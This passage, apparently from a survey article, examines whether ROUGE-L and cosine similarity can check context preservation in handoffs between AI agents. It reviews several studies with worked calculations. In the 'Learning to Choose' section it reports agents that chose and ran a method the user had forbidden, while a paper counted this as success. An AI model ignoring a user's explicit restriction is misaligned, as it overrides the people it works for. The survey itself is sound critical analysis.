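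The second description would be a problem in a handoff. If agents' texts scored like the benchmark's sentences, a threshold of 0.6 would accept many pairs that differ in important information. The ratings are medians, so half of the pairs in each group were rated lower.

There are good reasons to doubt that agents' texts behave like those sentences. The benchmark's texts are short, so they fit within the encoder's limit and suffer little dilution. Its pairs also range from unrelated to equivalent, whereas two agents working on one task nearly always write about the same topic. Pairs are easier to rank when some have nothing in common, so the correlation would probably be lower among handoffs. Finally, the raters judged overall similarity, not whether a second agent could do its job with only one of the texts.

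Messages can have a high cosine even when they take opposing positions. In one thread of the forum simulation, messages that reused words such as "creators", "government" and "taxes" had cosines of 0.72–0.73, which Tomašević and colleagues place well above "roughly equivalent". Yet they describe the thread as an adversarial exchange in which the agents took contrasting positions. The shared topic seems to have been enough to produce the high cosines.

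### Is cosine the right way to compare embeddings?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows mathematically that cosine similarity can give arbitrary results. The proof concerns simple models that recommend items, such as films, to users. These models predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying matching numbers in the user's and the item's vectors and adding up the products. Some training methods optimize only these predictions, which leaves the vectors partly undetermined.

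For example, two items might have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at a right angle and so have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first number in every item's vector by 3 and divide the first number in every user's vector by 3, the changes cancel out and every prediction stays the same. But the item vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both versions of the model predict what users like equally well, so the training doesn't determine which cosine is right.

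Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models trained with one of the two methods they examined. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, which include text encoders, but did not prove it. One remedy they suggest is to train the model on cosine itself, as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was. Rescaling that model's vectors would change the cosines that training adjusted, so the objection is weaker there. The meaning of such an encoder's cosine depends largely on the training pairs, so the problem of shared topics applies here too.

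In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) tested whether embeddings that lie close together contain the same information. They used four BERT-family models to embed each sentence in different ways, for example by averaging its token vectors or by using only the vector of the special marker. They then compared how well simple classifiers performed a large set of language tasks, such as checking grammar, with each kind of embedding.

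With the model Electra, the average and the marker's vector were almost at a right angle, but they did about equally well on the tasks. With RoBERTa, the two were very close together, but their results differed widely. Nastase and Merlo conclude that cosine is a shallow measure because it doesn't pick out the weighted combinations of a vector's numbers that hold information about language. However, nobody had tuned these models for comparing sentences, and a handoff check would embed both texts in the same way. The experiment is better evidence that vectors with a low cosine can share information than that the scores of a purpose-built encoder are meaningless.

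The best argument for cosine is that it ranks short texts well in practice. Parupudi compared it with eighteen other simple formulas on seven sets of sentence pairs. On the ten encoders whose vectors were well spread out, the best alternative improved the average correlation with human labels by only 0.001, and cosine's average correlation on the STS Benchmark was 0.86. These ten included E5-large, even though it gives random pairs high scores. Other formulas helped noticeably only on the nine encoders whose vectors varied mostly in a few directions, and most of those encoders were plain language models that had not been trained to compare sentences.

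But ranking is easier than judging a single handoff. A search engine only has to put the relevant documents above the irrelevant ones, so it doesn't matter if every score is 0.3 too high. A handoff check usually compares the score for one pair of texts with a fixed threshold, so the value itself matters. Parupudi found that the differences in error between formulas nearly disappeared after fitting a curve that converted scores into human labels. A developer could fit such a curve for a particular encoder, but would need human ratings of real handoffs.

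Even the ranking of pairs gets worse when the two texts share most of their words. On pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not, cosine's average correlation with the labels was 0.59 for the ten well-spread encoders. It was 0.24 on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs built by scrambling words so that sentences with different meanings look alike. Handoffs in which the second agent reuses the first agent's wording are probably closer to PAWS than to the Quora pairs.

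## How have the two scores been used between agents?

Some systems use text similarity to check that a handoff worked, while others use it to catch agents that repeat each other. *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (Dhrif, 2025) describes a system that adjusts the prompts of several specialized agents and chooses which agent acts next. The paper uses both scores together to check handoffs. Its "context preservation score" is the ROUGE-L between one agent's last response and the next agent's first response, averaged over all the handoffs in a conversation.

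Dhrif also uses cosine similarity, counting a handoff as successful only if the receiving agent's first response has a cosine above 0.7 with the previous context and the agent completes the task without asking for clarification. A whole conversation succeeds only if a rule-based check finds the expected output and no cosine falls below 0.5. The paper doesn't name the encoder, so these thresholds are hard to interpret. With E5-large, for example, random pairs of texts average 0.70. Oddly, a conversation can also succeed when all its handoffs fail, for example if each has a cosine of 0.6.

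Dhrif tested the system on 1,000 conversations generated from templates. Grammar rules filled in the templates, with 50 for questions, 30 for responses and 20 for triggering handoffs. The system handed off a conversation automatically when it became complex enough. For example, it brought in a knowledge specialist when a conversation had more than 20 named entities, and a reasoning specialist when a chain of inferences had more than four steps. The comparison systems were a baseline without coordination and three methods for improving single-agent prompts, which Dhrif adapted for several agents.

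| System | Context score (ROUGE-L) | Handoff success | Conversation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated baseline | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| AMPO | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| P4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Clinical prompt optimization | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Dhrif's system | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The abstract reports the rise from 0.72 to 0.89 as a 23% improvement in "logical consistency", but ROUGE-L doesn't measure logic. In the refund example, the text that reversed an instruction scored 0.96 and the faithful paraphrase scored 0.15.

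### What a ROUGE-L of 0.89 requires

If two responses are equally long, a score of 0.89 means that 89% of their words match in order. If their lengths differ, the length ceiling applies:

2 × shorter / (shorter + longer) ≥ 0.89, so shorter / longer ≥ 0.80

To score 0.89 against a 100-word response, the next agent's response must have between about 80 and 125 words. At either extreme, every word of the shorter text must also appear in the longer one, in the same order. Since 0.89 is an average, some pairs may be less alike, but at most 22% of the conversations could have averaged 0.5 or less.

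This result is strange because a reasoning specialist that takes over from a knowledge specialist should write something new rather than repeat nearly nine-tenths of the previous response. Templates could easily produce such scores. Two 45-word responses that share 40 words of fixed wording score at least 0.89, even if the other five words all differ.

The baseline agents scored 0.72 without any coordination, which also suggests that most of the overlap doesn't come from Dhrif's method. A simple control would be to score pairs of responses from different conversations, which share templates but no context. If those pairs also scored around 0.7, only the part of the score above that level could reflect context. The paper reports neither this control nor human ratings of whether context survived.

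Dhrif's method might also raise the overlap directly. The system represents each agent's prompt as a list of numbers and repeatedly moves it toward the prompts of neighboring agents:

new prompt = old prompt + α × (weighted sum of the neighbors' differences from it) + a term for better performance

If two agents' prompts were the single numbers 0 and 10, and α were 0.2, one update without the performance term would move them to 2 and 8, shrinking the gap from 10 to 6. Agents with similar instructions will probably write similar responses, whether or not any facts pass between them. This is an inference. Dhrif didn't test it, but does name this consensus mechanism in the abstract as the main source of the system's gains.

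### When success includes similarity

Context scores and success rates rise together in Dhrif's results, but this is weak evidence that ROUGE-L predicts success, because Dhrif's definition of success already requires similar texts. An agent that finished its task but reported the result in very different words could fail on cosine similarity alone. Dhrif also attributes 68% of failures to context loss, which is not very informative because low cosine similarity is one of the ways to fail. A fairer test would use the share of conversations that produced the expected output, whatever their cosine similarity, but the paper gives only the combined figure.

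The success rate is also 0.02 below the context score in all five rows. The context score is an average of word overlap and the success rate is a share of conversations, so there is no obvious reason for the gap to be constant, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

Other parts of the paper are hard to reconcile. In the text, the improvement in context preservation has a moderate effect size, with a Cohen's d of about 0.5 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), but the table of effect sizes gives 0.73 to 1.42. The table doesn't identify the measure it covers, and the differences it lists fit the context scores and the success rates equally well. According to the abstract, performance falls sharply after 10 handoffs, while the caption of a chart of context scores reports "minimal degradation" after 14 conversation turns. Both could be true, since a turn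 need not involve a handoff, but the paper doesn't explain how the two results are related.

Dhrif reports one result that counts against the score. Factual information scored 0.96 for preservation, but relationships between ideas scored only 0.71. Dhrif suggests that the system's vectors capture surface similarity but miss deeper connections in the reasoning. That seems plausible, although the paper doesn't explain how facts and relationships were scored separately, which ROUGE-L can't do by itself. Dhrif also acknowledges that using synthetic conversations limits how far the results apply to the real world, and presents the results as evidence of what the system can do under idealized conditions.

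### Cosine checkpoints

Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose*, use cosine similarity to stop errors before they spread. Their agents perform sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much each input of a simulation affects its output. A strategy agent chooses a method, other agents write and run the code, and an evaluating agent scores the result. The system uses these scores to learn which methods work best. If the code runs a different method from the one the strategy agent chose, the system attributes the score to the wrong method.

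To prevent this, the system uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare texts at seven points:

| Checkpoint | Texts compared | Starting threshold | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP1 | User's message and structured description of the problem | 0.25 | Retry |
| CP2 | Chosen method and problem description | 0.30 | Retry |
| CP3 | Code template and strategy | 0.30 | Warning |
| CP4 | Plan for the code and strategy | 0.35 | Retry |
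| CP5 | Finished code and strategy | 0.35 | Retry or warning |
| CP6 | Evaluation and actual results | 0.30 | Warning |
| CP7 | New method and previous method | 0.35 (too similar fails) | Warning |

(The paper is inconsistent about CP5. A table says that it blocks the code, but the text says that it doesn't, because cosine is "a noisy signal" when one text is code and the other is prose.)

These thresholds are much lower than Dhrif's, partly because the texts are of such different kinds. Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues checked them against the cosines of unrelated texts from the same field. This is better than picking a round number because it accounts for the encoder's scale and the vocabulary shared by texts in the field. But passing shows only that two texts are more alike than an unrelated pair, and they may still describe different methods. The thresholds also change during a session,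 and can fall by up to 0.10 if the agents' texts keep matching poorly.

In one experiment, the user told the system not to use Sobol indices, a common method, and suggested alternatives such as Chatterjee's. The researchers ran the system three times with the checkpoints and three times without them. The strategy agent still chose Sobol in all six runs. The code ran Sobol in all three runs with checkpoints, but without them it ran Sobol, Chatterjee and the Morris method once each.

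The paper treats this as a success for the checkpoints because the code always matched the strategy agent's choice. The checkpoints may have protected that choice, but the user had forbidden it. The only run that used a method the user had suggested had no checkpoints, and the paper counts it as a mismatch. CP2 objected in two of the checkpointed runs, but in the one the paper describes in detail, the strategy agent then proposed Sobol again and the proposal went through.

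The sample also has only six runs, so chance alone would put both mismatches in the group without checkpoints one time in five.

A second experiment gives the checkpoints better support. After the strategy agent chose Sobol, the researchers secretly changed its report to say Morris. Without CP5, the system ran Morris and its result scored 7 points. With CP5, the cosine similarity between the code and the original report fell below the threshold, so another agent rewrote the code with a suitable method, and the result scored 95 points. A simple check that the method's name in the code matched the name in the original report would also have caught the error. The paper has no human ratings of whether the texts that passed agreed in meaning.

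### Comparing an agent with its earlier self

Similarity can also track one agent over time. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, considers agents whose behavior slowly changes over hundreds of interactions, such as a financial agent that gradually shifts its emphasis from risks to opportunities. To detect such changes, Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index with twelve parts. One part is the cosine similarity between an agent's outputs for equivalent inputs at different times, computed with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

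Embeddings suit this comparison better than they suit a handoff. If the inputs are equivalent and the agent's job hasn't changed, its outputs should be similar, so a fall in similarity is at least a reason to investigate. But it does not show whether the next agent received what it needed. Rath's index measures handoffs separately, by counting how many messages the agents need to delegate a task.

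The index ranges from 0 to 1 and triggers an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Cosine similarity has little influence on that alarm. It is one of three parts of response consistency, which makes up 30% of the index, so cosine contributes 10%. If every other part were perfect, cosine could fall from 1 to 0 and the index would still be 0.90.

Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels for correct answers. Tasks succeeded 87.3% of the time in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures are projections, since the workflows were simulated and no people rated the outputs. They don't show that the alarm would catch drift in a real system, or that cosine similarity adds anything to the index's other eleven parts.

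Rath also suggests that embeddings are less sensitive than human judges to subtle changes in meaning. The paper's evidence for this is weak, because response consistency fell by 45% over 500 interactions, only slightly less than the 46% for the category that fell fastest. But the financial agent shows why it could be true, since reports on a company's opportunities and reports on its risks share a topic.

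### Similarity as redundancy

Researchers who want agents to contribute different ideas treat similarity as a fault. *GEMMAS* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had four agents work on the same math problems and exchange messages over two rounds before another agent gave the final answer. It computed an Information Diversity Score, which is 1 minus the average similarity of agents that communicate with each other. Similarity is the mean of two cosines, one between BERT embeddings and the other between word counts that give more weight to rarer words.

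In this scheme, agents that repeat each other waste computation. Putting Dhrif's ROUGE-L scores into the same formula would give Dhrif's system a diversity of 0.11 and the uncoordinated baseline 0.28. The ranking of all five systems would reverse, and the system that best preserves context would rank as the most redundant.

Lee and colleagues set no threshold for diversity but report it alongside accuracy. In their main example, with grade-school math problems and the model Qwen 2.5, a system with a diversity of 0.44 answered 87.4% correctly and one with 0.39 answered 85.6%. They use this to argue that systems with similar accuracy can collaborate quite differently.

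Their other results differ on whether more diversity goes with higher accuracy. With the same model, the most accurate system on a set of algebra problems got 59.6% right and had a diversity score of 0.38, while the least accurate got 50.4% right and had a diversity score of 0.52. On a broader set of math questions, the most diverse system was also the most accurate. One possible reason for the mixed results is that one of the four agents was assigned to propose plausible but wrong solutions, which can raise the diversity score as much as good new ideas do. The tests covered only math problems and two small models, and included no human assessment.

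In *MASCOT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of redundancy, in groups of agents that offer emotional support. In one example, a user remembers being lonely after moving overseas with a new baby. The agents in a rival system take turns telling the user that such feelings are understandable and valid. In the MASCOT system, one agent acknowledges the loneliness, another asks what strengths the user drew on, and a third praises the user's resilience.

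To measure repetition, Wang and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which counts short runs of words that the agents' turns share, instead of ROUGE-L or cosine. They also used a language model to classify whether one turn followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The results suggest that an agent can repeat too little as well as too much:

| System | Self-BLEU (overlap) | Quality, conversations about negative emotions (0–100) |
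|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples | 0.551 | 60.7 |
| MASCOT | 0.316 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o conversations | 0.182 | 44.1 |

The fine-tuned system repeated the least but had the lowest quality, according to an LLM judge. Its agents also contradicted each other most often, in about a fifth of turn pairs. Wang and colleagues call this "poorly coordinated diversity". Human raters preferred MASCOT to the system with the most overlap in 69% of 200 judgments. But they compared whole responses, so the study doesn't show how much of the preference was due to less repetition.

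Redundancy matters most in debates, where agents try to correct each other's answers. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) uses a language model to select the answers that disagree most and pass only those to the next round. If most agents have already given the same answer, another copy adds no information, but a dissenting answer might lead them to reconsider.

### Why the same score can be good or bad

Two of the checkpoints in *Learning to Choose* treat high similarity in opposite ways. CP4 compares the plan for the code with the strategy, and CP7 compares a new method with the previous one. Both use the same encoder and a starting threshold of 0.35. A cosine similarity of 0.6 passes CP4 because the plan should follow the strategy, but it triggers a warning at CP7 because the system should try different methods.

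Popular software for building AI applications also uses high similarity both to accept texts and to discard them. Frias examined 11 pieces of software that seemed to use similarity checks and found that 9 compared cosine similarity with a threshold, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. LlamaIndex accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer reaches 0.8, while LangChain's redundancy filter discards a document as a duplicate at 0.95.

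These uses don't contradict each other, because the scores measure only resemblance, and the right amount of resemblance depends on the second agent's job. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) treats resemblance largely neutrally, using cosine distance and two measures of shared words to track whether two models in conversation become more alike.

When researchers call resemblance "context preservation" or "diversity", the score seems to show whether the agent did well. This can be misleading under either name. The faithful paraphrase in the refund example kept everything and added nothing, but judged by ROUGE-L, it would count as lost context if the score measures preservation and as a new contribution if it measures diversity. The reversed instruction would pass as well-preserved context or as harmless repetition.

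## How closely do the scores follow human judgement?

In early tests of ROUGE-L, Lin found that its scores agreed closely with human ratings of single-document summaries. The summaries came from annual evaluations of summarizing programs, held from 2001 to 2003. Lin calculated each program's average ROUGE score and average human score, then computed the Pearson correlation between the two. A Pearson correlation is 1 if one quantity rises in a straight line with the other, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

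*Neural Text Summarization* (2019), however, reports only weak correlations between ROUGE and human ratings, and notes that Lin's test conditions differed substantially from those in which people now build summarizers. A bigger problem for handoffs is that Lin correlated average scores, while a handoff check has to judge one text at a time.

### Ranking systems and judging single texts

A score can rank systems perfectly and still be worse than useless for single texts. Suppose that two systems each write three replies, with these invented ratings and scores:

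| | Human ratings | Similarity scores | Average rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5, 4, 3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| System B | 3, 2, 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |

System A has both the higher average score and the higher average human rating. Within each system, however, the score ranks the replies in the reverse of the human order. A developer could therefore use the score to choose the better system, but using it to reject system A's worst reply would remove the best one.

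The system-level correlation is the correlation between systems' average metric scores and their average human scores. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes it from the summary-level correlation, which is calculated across different systems' summaries of the same document, then averaged over all documents. Neither correlation is enough to justify a fixed threshold for handoffs between agents, because a score of 0.6 has to indicate the same degree of context preservation for a refund as for a software bug.

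It is hard even to rank systems that are close in quality. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reanalyzed two collections of human-rated news summaries, one from 16 systems and one from 25. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of system pairs that a score and people rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. If they agree on 75 pairs out of 100, tau is 0.5.

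The systems in such collections differ a lot in quality, so many pairs are easy to rank, but new systems are usually only slightly better than old ones. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found an average improvement of 0.5 points out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words. Among pairs of systems that differed by less than that, their best estimate of tau was near 0, meaning ROUGE-1 agreed with human judgement about half the time, as chance would. BERTScore also did much worse on close pairs than on all pairs.

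These estimates are rough because people rated only 100 summaries per system. By the usual method, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2's correlation in one of the collections ran from −0.09 to 0.84, a range that includes anything from no correlation to a strong one.

### Replies in conversation

Conversation is a harder test than summarizing because a message can have many good replies. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They paired each conversation with one reply written by a person, three produced by models, and one random reply. Volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues then checked whether replies that resembled the one in the original conversation got higher ratings.

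The scores mostly didn't follow human judgement. ROUGE-L's correlation with the ratings was 0.10 on Twitter and 0.06 on Ubuntu. For the cosine similarity of averaged word embeddings, it was 0.20 and −0.16. With only 100 replies in each set, a correlation must be about 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance, so ROUGE-L's true correlation could have been zero. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers into two random groups, the groups' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.95, so unreliable raters don't explain the weak results.

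In one example where embedding scores were misleading, a Twitter user who had never felt sadder was deciding whether to tell a friend the long story behind it. The next message in the original conversation was an offer to listen. A model instead generated a reply saying how happy it was for the other person. This reply received high embedding scores, perhaps because "happy" and "welcome" have similar embeddings, but the volunteers rated it poorly.

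This study used an older, simpler kind of embedding that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the surrounding text. Liu and colleagues concluded that averaging these vectors measures little more than whether a reply is on topic. They expected embeddings of whole sentences to do better.

Their warning about averages still applies, because averaging over thousands of texts can make a comparison precise without making it valid. On the Ubuntu conversations, the embedding score put a newer model clearly ahead of two simple baselines, at 0.65 against 0.57 and 0.54, with margins of error of only 0.003. But the same score had no significant correlation with human ratings of single Ubuntu replies.

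### Modern encoders and professional writers

Subasic and colleagues ran a much larger test with recent models. They hired professional writers to script everyday conversations, such as choosing a phone, canceling a subscription or solving a math problem. Their dataset, UPHELD, has 800 conversations with about 11 turns each. At each turn, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Five annotators compared its message with the writer's without being told the source of either. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the two had the same content. They also rated whether the style matched and whether the model's message was a reasonable way to continue.

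The dataset covers about 30,700 candidate messages. Subasic and colleagues tested how well 12 automatic scores matched the ratings. Four of the scores compared words, four compared embeddings and four came from LLM judges. The researchers then repeated the test on two other sets of conversations. In LLM Arena, the reference was the chatbot reply that most people had preferred, and in Topical-Chat it was the next message in a conversation between two people. These are some of the correlations with human ratings of content:

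| Score | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge, yes or no, with explanation | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5, with explanation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

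Squaring the Pearson correlation between a score and the human ratings gives the share of the variation in the ratings that a linear fit explains. On UPHELD, that share is 34% for cosine and 10% for ROUGE-L. On LLM Arena it is 17% for both, and on Topical-Chat it is 16% for cosine and 12% for ROUGE-L. Even the highest of these shares leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

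Cosine did much better than the embeddings of 2016, but its 0.58 is well below the rank correlation of 0.82 that Tomašević and colleagues found on short sentence pairs. Even 0.58 may overstate how well cosine follows human judgement, because UPHELD, like those sentence pairs, includes some unrelated texts (random messages used to check the annotators).

The style ratings allow a test of discriminant validity, which asks whether a score tracks something other than what it should. In these conversations, ROUGE-L tracked similarity in style about as well as similarity in content. Its correlations with content and style were 0.32 and 0.29 on UPHELD, and 0.41 and 0.48 on LLM Arena. Cosine separated content from style better on UPHELD (0.58 and 0.41) but not on LLM Arena (0.41 and 0.42). Messages with the same content may tend to share a style, so some overlap is natural.

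The figures for the LLM judges are hard to compare with the others. Subasic and colleagues used Pearson correlations for numerical scores, an equivalent for yes-or-no answers, and Cramér's V for scores in categories, which apparently include the judges' ratings from 1 to 5. Cramér's V ignores the order of the categories, and squaring it doesn't give a share of variance. The judge with the lowest correlation, 0.23, was also prompted to assess whether the message seemed natural and human-generated instead of whether it had the same content.

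### Disagreement among the annotators

The annotators often disagreed about what counts as the same content. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This probably understates their agreement a little, since ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. But all five annotators gave the same rating only about a quarter of the time. Because the ratings are partly noise, no automatic score can match them closely.

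The automatic scores correlated much more strongly with human ratings when the annotators agreed with each other. In a separate analysis, the correlation with the content ratings rose from 0.33 for all messages to 0.68 for those on which all five annotators agreed when using ROUGE-L, and from 0.33 to 0.83 when using the yes-or-no LLM judge. Part of this improvement must come from less noise in the ratings, but the messages were probably easier to judge too. Annotators agreed most on the random messages and on rephrased versions of the writer's own message, which are the most obvious cases of different and identical content.

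The annotators' instructions also made their ratings a poor measure of context preservation. Annotators could give at most 3 out of 5 to a message that contained everything in the writer's message but was wordier or more detailed. In one example, a student asks how much money Janet has left after two transactions. The writer's reply gives the answer, $3.50, and offers to explain it. The model's reply works through the steps and reaches $3.50. One annotator gave the model's reply 2 out of 5 for content, although an agent that needed Janet's balance could have used either reply.

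Such a rule favors ROUGE-L, which also falls when one text is much longer than the other. But the rule doesn't seem to explain why the LLM judges did badly. When Subasic and colleagues gave a judge the same instructions as the annotators, its correlation with the content ratings fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36.

### Combining the scores

Combining the scores should help if their errors differ. Subasic and colleagues trained three simple models to predict the human ratings from all the automatic scores. The best on UPHELD was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions correlated with the content ratings at 0.63, so it accounted for 40% of the variation, compared with 34% for cosine alone. The paper describes the improvement over the best single score as 30–40%, but for content the correlation rose by only 9%.

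The random forest did badly on conversations it had not trained on, with correlations of 0.23 on LLM Arena and 0.32 on Topical-Chat, both lower than cosine's. Linear regression, which simply gives each score a weight and adds them up, did better there:

| Combination | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

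On each dataset, combining the scores with linear regression worked only about as well as using the best single score. But the best single score differed by dataset (cosine on UPHELD, ROUGE-Lsum on LLM Arena and the yes-or-no judge on Topical-Chat), and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Combining scores therefore seems useful mainly for reducing the risk of picking the wrong one.

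### Similar content and good replies

The annotators' third question was whether a message was a reasonable way to continue the conversation, which is closer to what most second agents are meant to do. They answered it without considering the writer's message. On UPHELD, the correlation with these ratings was 0.01 for cosine similarity and 0.12 for ROUGE-L. By this measure, a message's similarity to the expected one was almost unrelated to whether it was reasonable.

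The result is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the annotators found more than 80% of the messages from every model reasonable, which left little variation for any score to predict. But a developer who wants to catch the few bad messages faces the same imbalance, and neither score would help much.

### Right and wrong answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests ROUGE-L against a stricter standard, whether an answer is factually correct. The paper is about hallucination detectors, which are meant to flag false answers without a correct answer for comparison. To evaluate a detector, researchers first need to know which answers are false. Many label an answer false if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer is below 0.3.

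The researchers checked this practice on 200 answers that Mistral 7B, a small language model, gave to questions from real Google searches. Three people labeled each answer, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.80). An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, also labeled the answers after reading the question and the reference answer. The paper reports agreement with the human labels of 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L.

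The paper doesn't define "agreement", but its other figures fit Cohen's kappa if people labeled 70 of the 200 answers false. The counts would then be:

| | ROUGE-L below 0.3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| False answers labeled false (of 70) | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers labeled false (of 130) | 100 | 24 |
| Labels that match people's (of 200) | 97 | 173 |
| Kappa | 0.142 | 0.723 |

So a value of 0.142 doesn't mean that ROUGE-L was right about 14% of the answers. It was right about nearly half, which is poor enough for a choice between two labels. Almost all of its mistakes were correct answers that it labeled false. (One passage in the paper describes the opposite problem, that ROUGE-L misses many hallucinations, but this contradicts the paper's own table.)

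The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, at least 76 of the 200 according to these counts. One of the two had to be wrong in each of those cases, so both would probably have agreed with people more often on a random sample. The gap between them would probably have been smaller too, because more of the sample would have been easy answers that both label correctly.

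ROUGE did better in other results from the paper. Across three sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.88 for answers by Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, and 0.83 for Mistral's. This means that if we pick one correct and one false answer at random, ROUGE scores the correct one higher more than 80% of the time. BERTScore did worse, at 0.77 and 0.73. The labels in this test came from the LLM judge instead of people, but the answers weren't selected for conflict.

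ROUGE-L therefore ranked answers fairly well, and much of its disagreement with the judge came from the threshold. With a cutoff of 0.3, it labeled only 7.8% of Mistral's answers to the Google questions correct, while the judge labeled 39.0% correct. After Mistral had seen five examples of short answers, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. For Llama with the same examples, they were 28.1% and 29.2%. The same threshold was about right overall for Llama but far too strict for Mistral on the same questions.

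### Long answers

Correct answers failed mainly because they were long. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied in a 12-word sentence that Jane Austen had published it in 1813. The reference answer was "1813". The two share one word, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 1/(12 + 1), or 0.15, and the answer counts as false. Another model's wrong answer, "23 episodes", scores 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

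In the paper's data, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether they were right or wrong. This was almost inevitable, because a 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words, and the references were usually much shorter.

This bias also distorted research on hallucination detectors. A detector that only measured the length of Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.93 on the Google questions when ROUGE-L supplied the labels, but 0.63 when the judge did. A more serious detector, based on the model's uncertainty about its own words, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. That is a drop of 31% from the starting value. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure.

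In the paper's repetition experiment, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing their content. After four repetitions, the AUROC of a detector tested against ROUGE-L labels had risen from 0.85 to 0.96 on the Google questions, with similar gains on the other two sets. The answers' ROUGE-L scores did not rise, but the experiment is easy to misread, partly because the caption above the results describes repetition as a way to manipulate ROUGE scores. The paper doesn't name the detector or explain exactly why it improved, but answer length affects many detectors as well as ROUGE-L's labels.

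Repetition would normally lower ROUGE-L when the reference is short. Writing the sentence about Jane Austen twice would reduce its score from 0.15 to 0.08.

### Why LLM judges did badly in one study and well in the other

On UPHELD, all four LLM judges did worse than cosine similarity. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge did far better than ROUGE-L. These results are compatible, partly because the judges were compared with different measures. The yes-or-no judge also beat ROUGE-L on UPHELD, by 0.40 to 0.32, and *The Illusion of Progress* didn't compare the cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings with its human labels.

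More importantly, the two sets of annotators judged different things. UPHELD's annotators rated how similar two messages were, which is a matter of degree and close to what cosine measures. The annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* decided whether an answer was correct. Resemblance to the reference is a poor guide to correctness, because many correct answers look nothing like the reference and many false ones closely resemble it. An LLM judge can mark a long sentence about Jane Austen as correct because it contains the right year. It would presumably also accept the long reply about Janet's $3.50, which an UPHELD annotator rated 2 out of 5.

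The annotators also agreed more about correctness (kappa 0.80) than about similarity of content (kappa 0.33), so the judge in *The Illusion of Progress* was compared with much more consistent human ratings. UPHELD fits this explanation, since its yes-or-no judge improved more than ROUGE-L did on messages that all five annotators rated the same.

Context preservation is closer to correctness than to similarity. A ban on contacting a customer either survives a handoff or doesn't, however much the wording changes. This is a reason to prefer an LLM judge to ROUGE-L or embedding similarity at a handoff, but the judge's agreement with humans may not reach a kappa of 0.72 there. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* had to find one short fact in an answer, while a judge at a handoff might have to check a dozen facts, decisions and limits, with no reference answer to show which matter.

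### From matching replies to successive agents

All these studies compare texts that serve the same purpose, such as two replies in one conversation or two answers to one question. When one agent hands work to another, their outputs often serve different purposes. None of the studies had people rate whether context was preserved from one agent's output to the next, and neither Dhrif nor Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues reported such ratings.

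The correlations might be lower at real handoffs, where the texts nearly always share a topic. They might be higher for agents that only relay or shorten a message, because the downstream text should then have the same content as the upstream one.

Sourati and colleagues came closer to this second case because they compared human texts with language models' rewrites of them. Four of the researchers rated 20 of the pairs on a three-point scale, where 3 meant only minor differences in content, and the average rating was 2.97. This supports their view that the rewrites kept most of the meaning, but it can't show whether cosine tracks human judgment, because there were almost no bad rewrites to check for low scores.

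## Can the meaning change while the score stays high?

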